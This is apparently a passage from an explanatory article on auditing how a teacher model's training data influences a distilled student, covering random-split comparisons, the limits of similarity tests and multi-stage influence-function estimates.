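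Because the split was random, this is better causal evidence than similarity alone. The two halves should be nearly identical, so the difference most likely arose because the teacher trained on one of them. However, each collection had only one split and one teacher. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison many times with different subsets, but drew them all from the same two halves. Training a second teacher on the other half would settle whether the teacher's training data caused the difference, since the difference should then reverse. For the smallest images, training a teacher took five days on one GPU, and training a student took another two to four.

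Even so, a student's similarity to a dataset doesn't show that the dataset caused a particular behavior. Applied to text, such a test might show that a student's writing is closer to the forum posts the teacher trained on than to posts from the same forum that the teacher never saw. That would be evidence that the training posts influenced the student, but the influence could be on slang or sentence length. The auditor would also need the unseen posts for comparison, and these would be hard to obtain if the teacher's developer had collected the whole forum.

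### Estimates that cross training stages

Some attribution methods already predict effects across more than one stage of training. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) estimates how pretraining data affect a model after fine-tuning, without retraining. The method applies whether fine-tuning updates the pretrained part of the model or leaves it fixed.

A score can plausibly explain why certain pretraining data helped and still be wrong about what removing them would do. The natural way to validate such a score is to remove some pretraining examples, repeat both stages with several seeds and compare the result with the prediction. The estimates of Zhang, Du and colleagues for skipping whole training stages, however, were checked by retraining.

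A good result on such a check would not show that an influence estimate works for distillation. Like a frozen-corpus test, an estimate that follows influence only through a model's weights ignores how removing the data would change the student's training corpus. It therefore needs to be tested separately against students whose teachers trained without the data.
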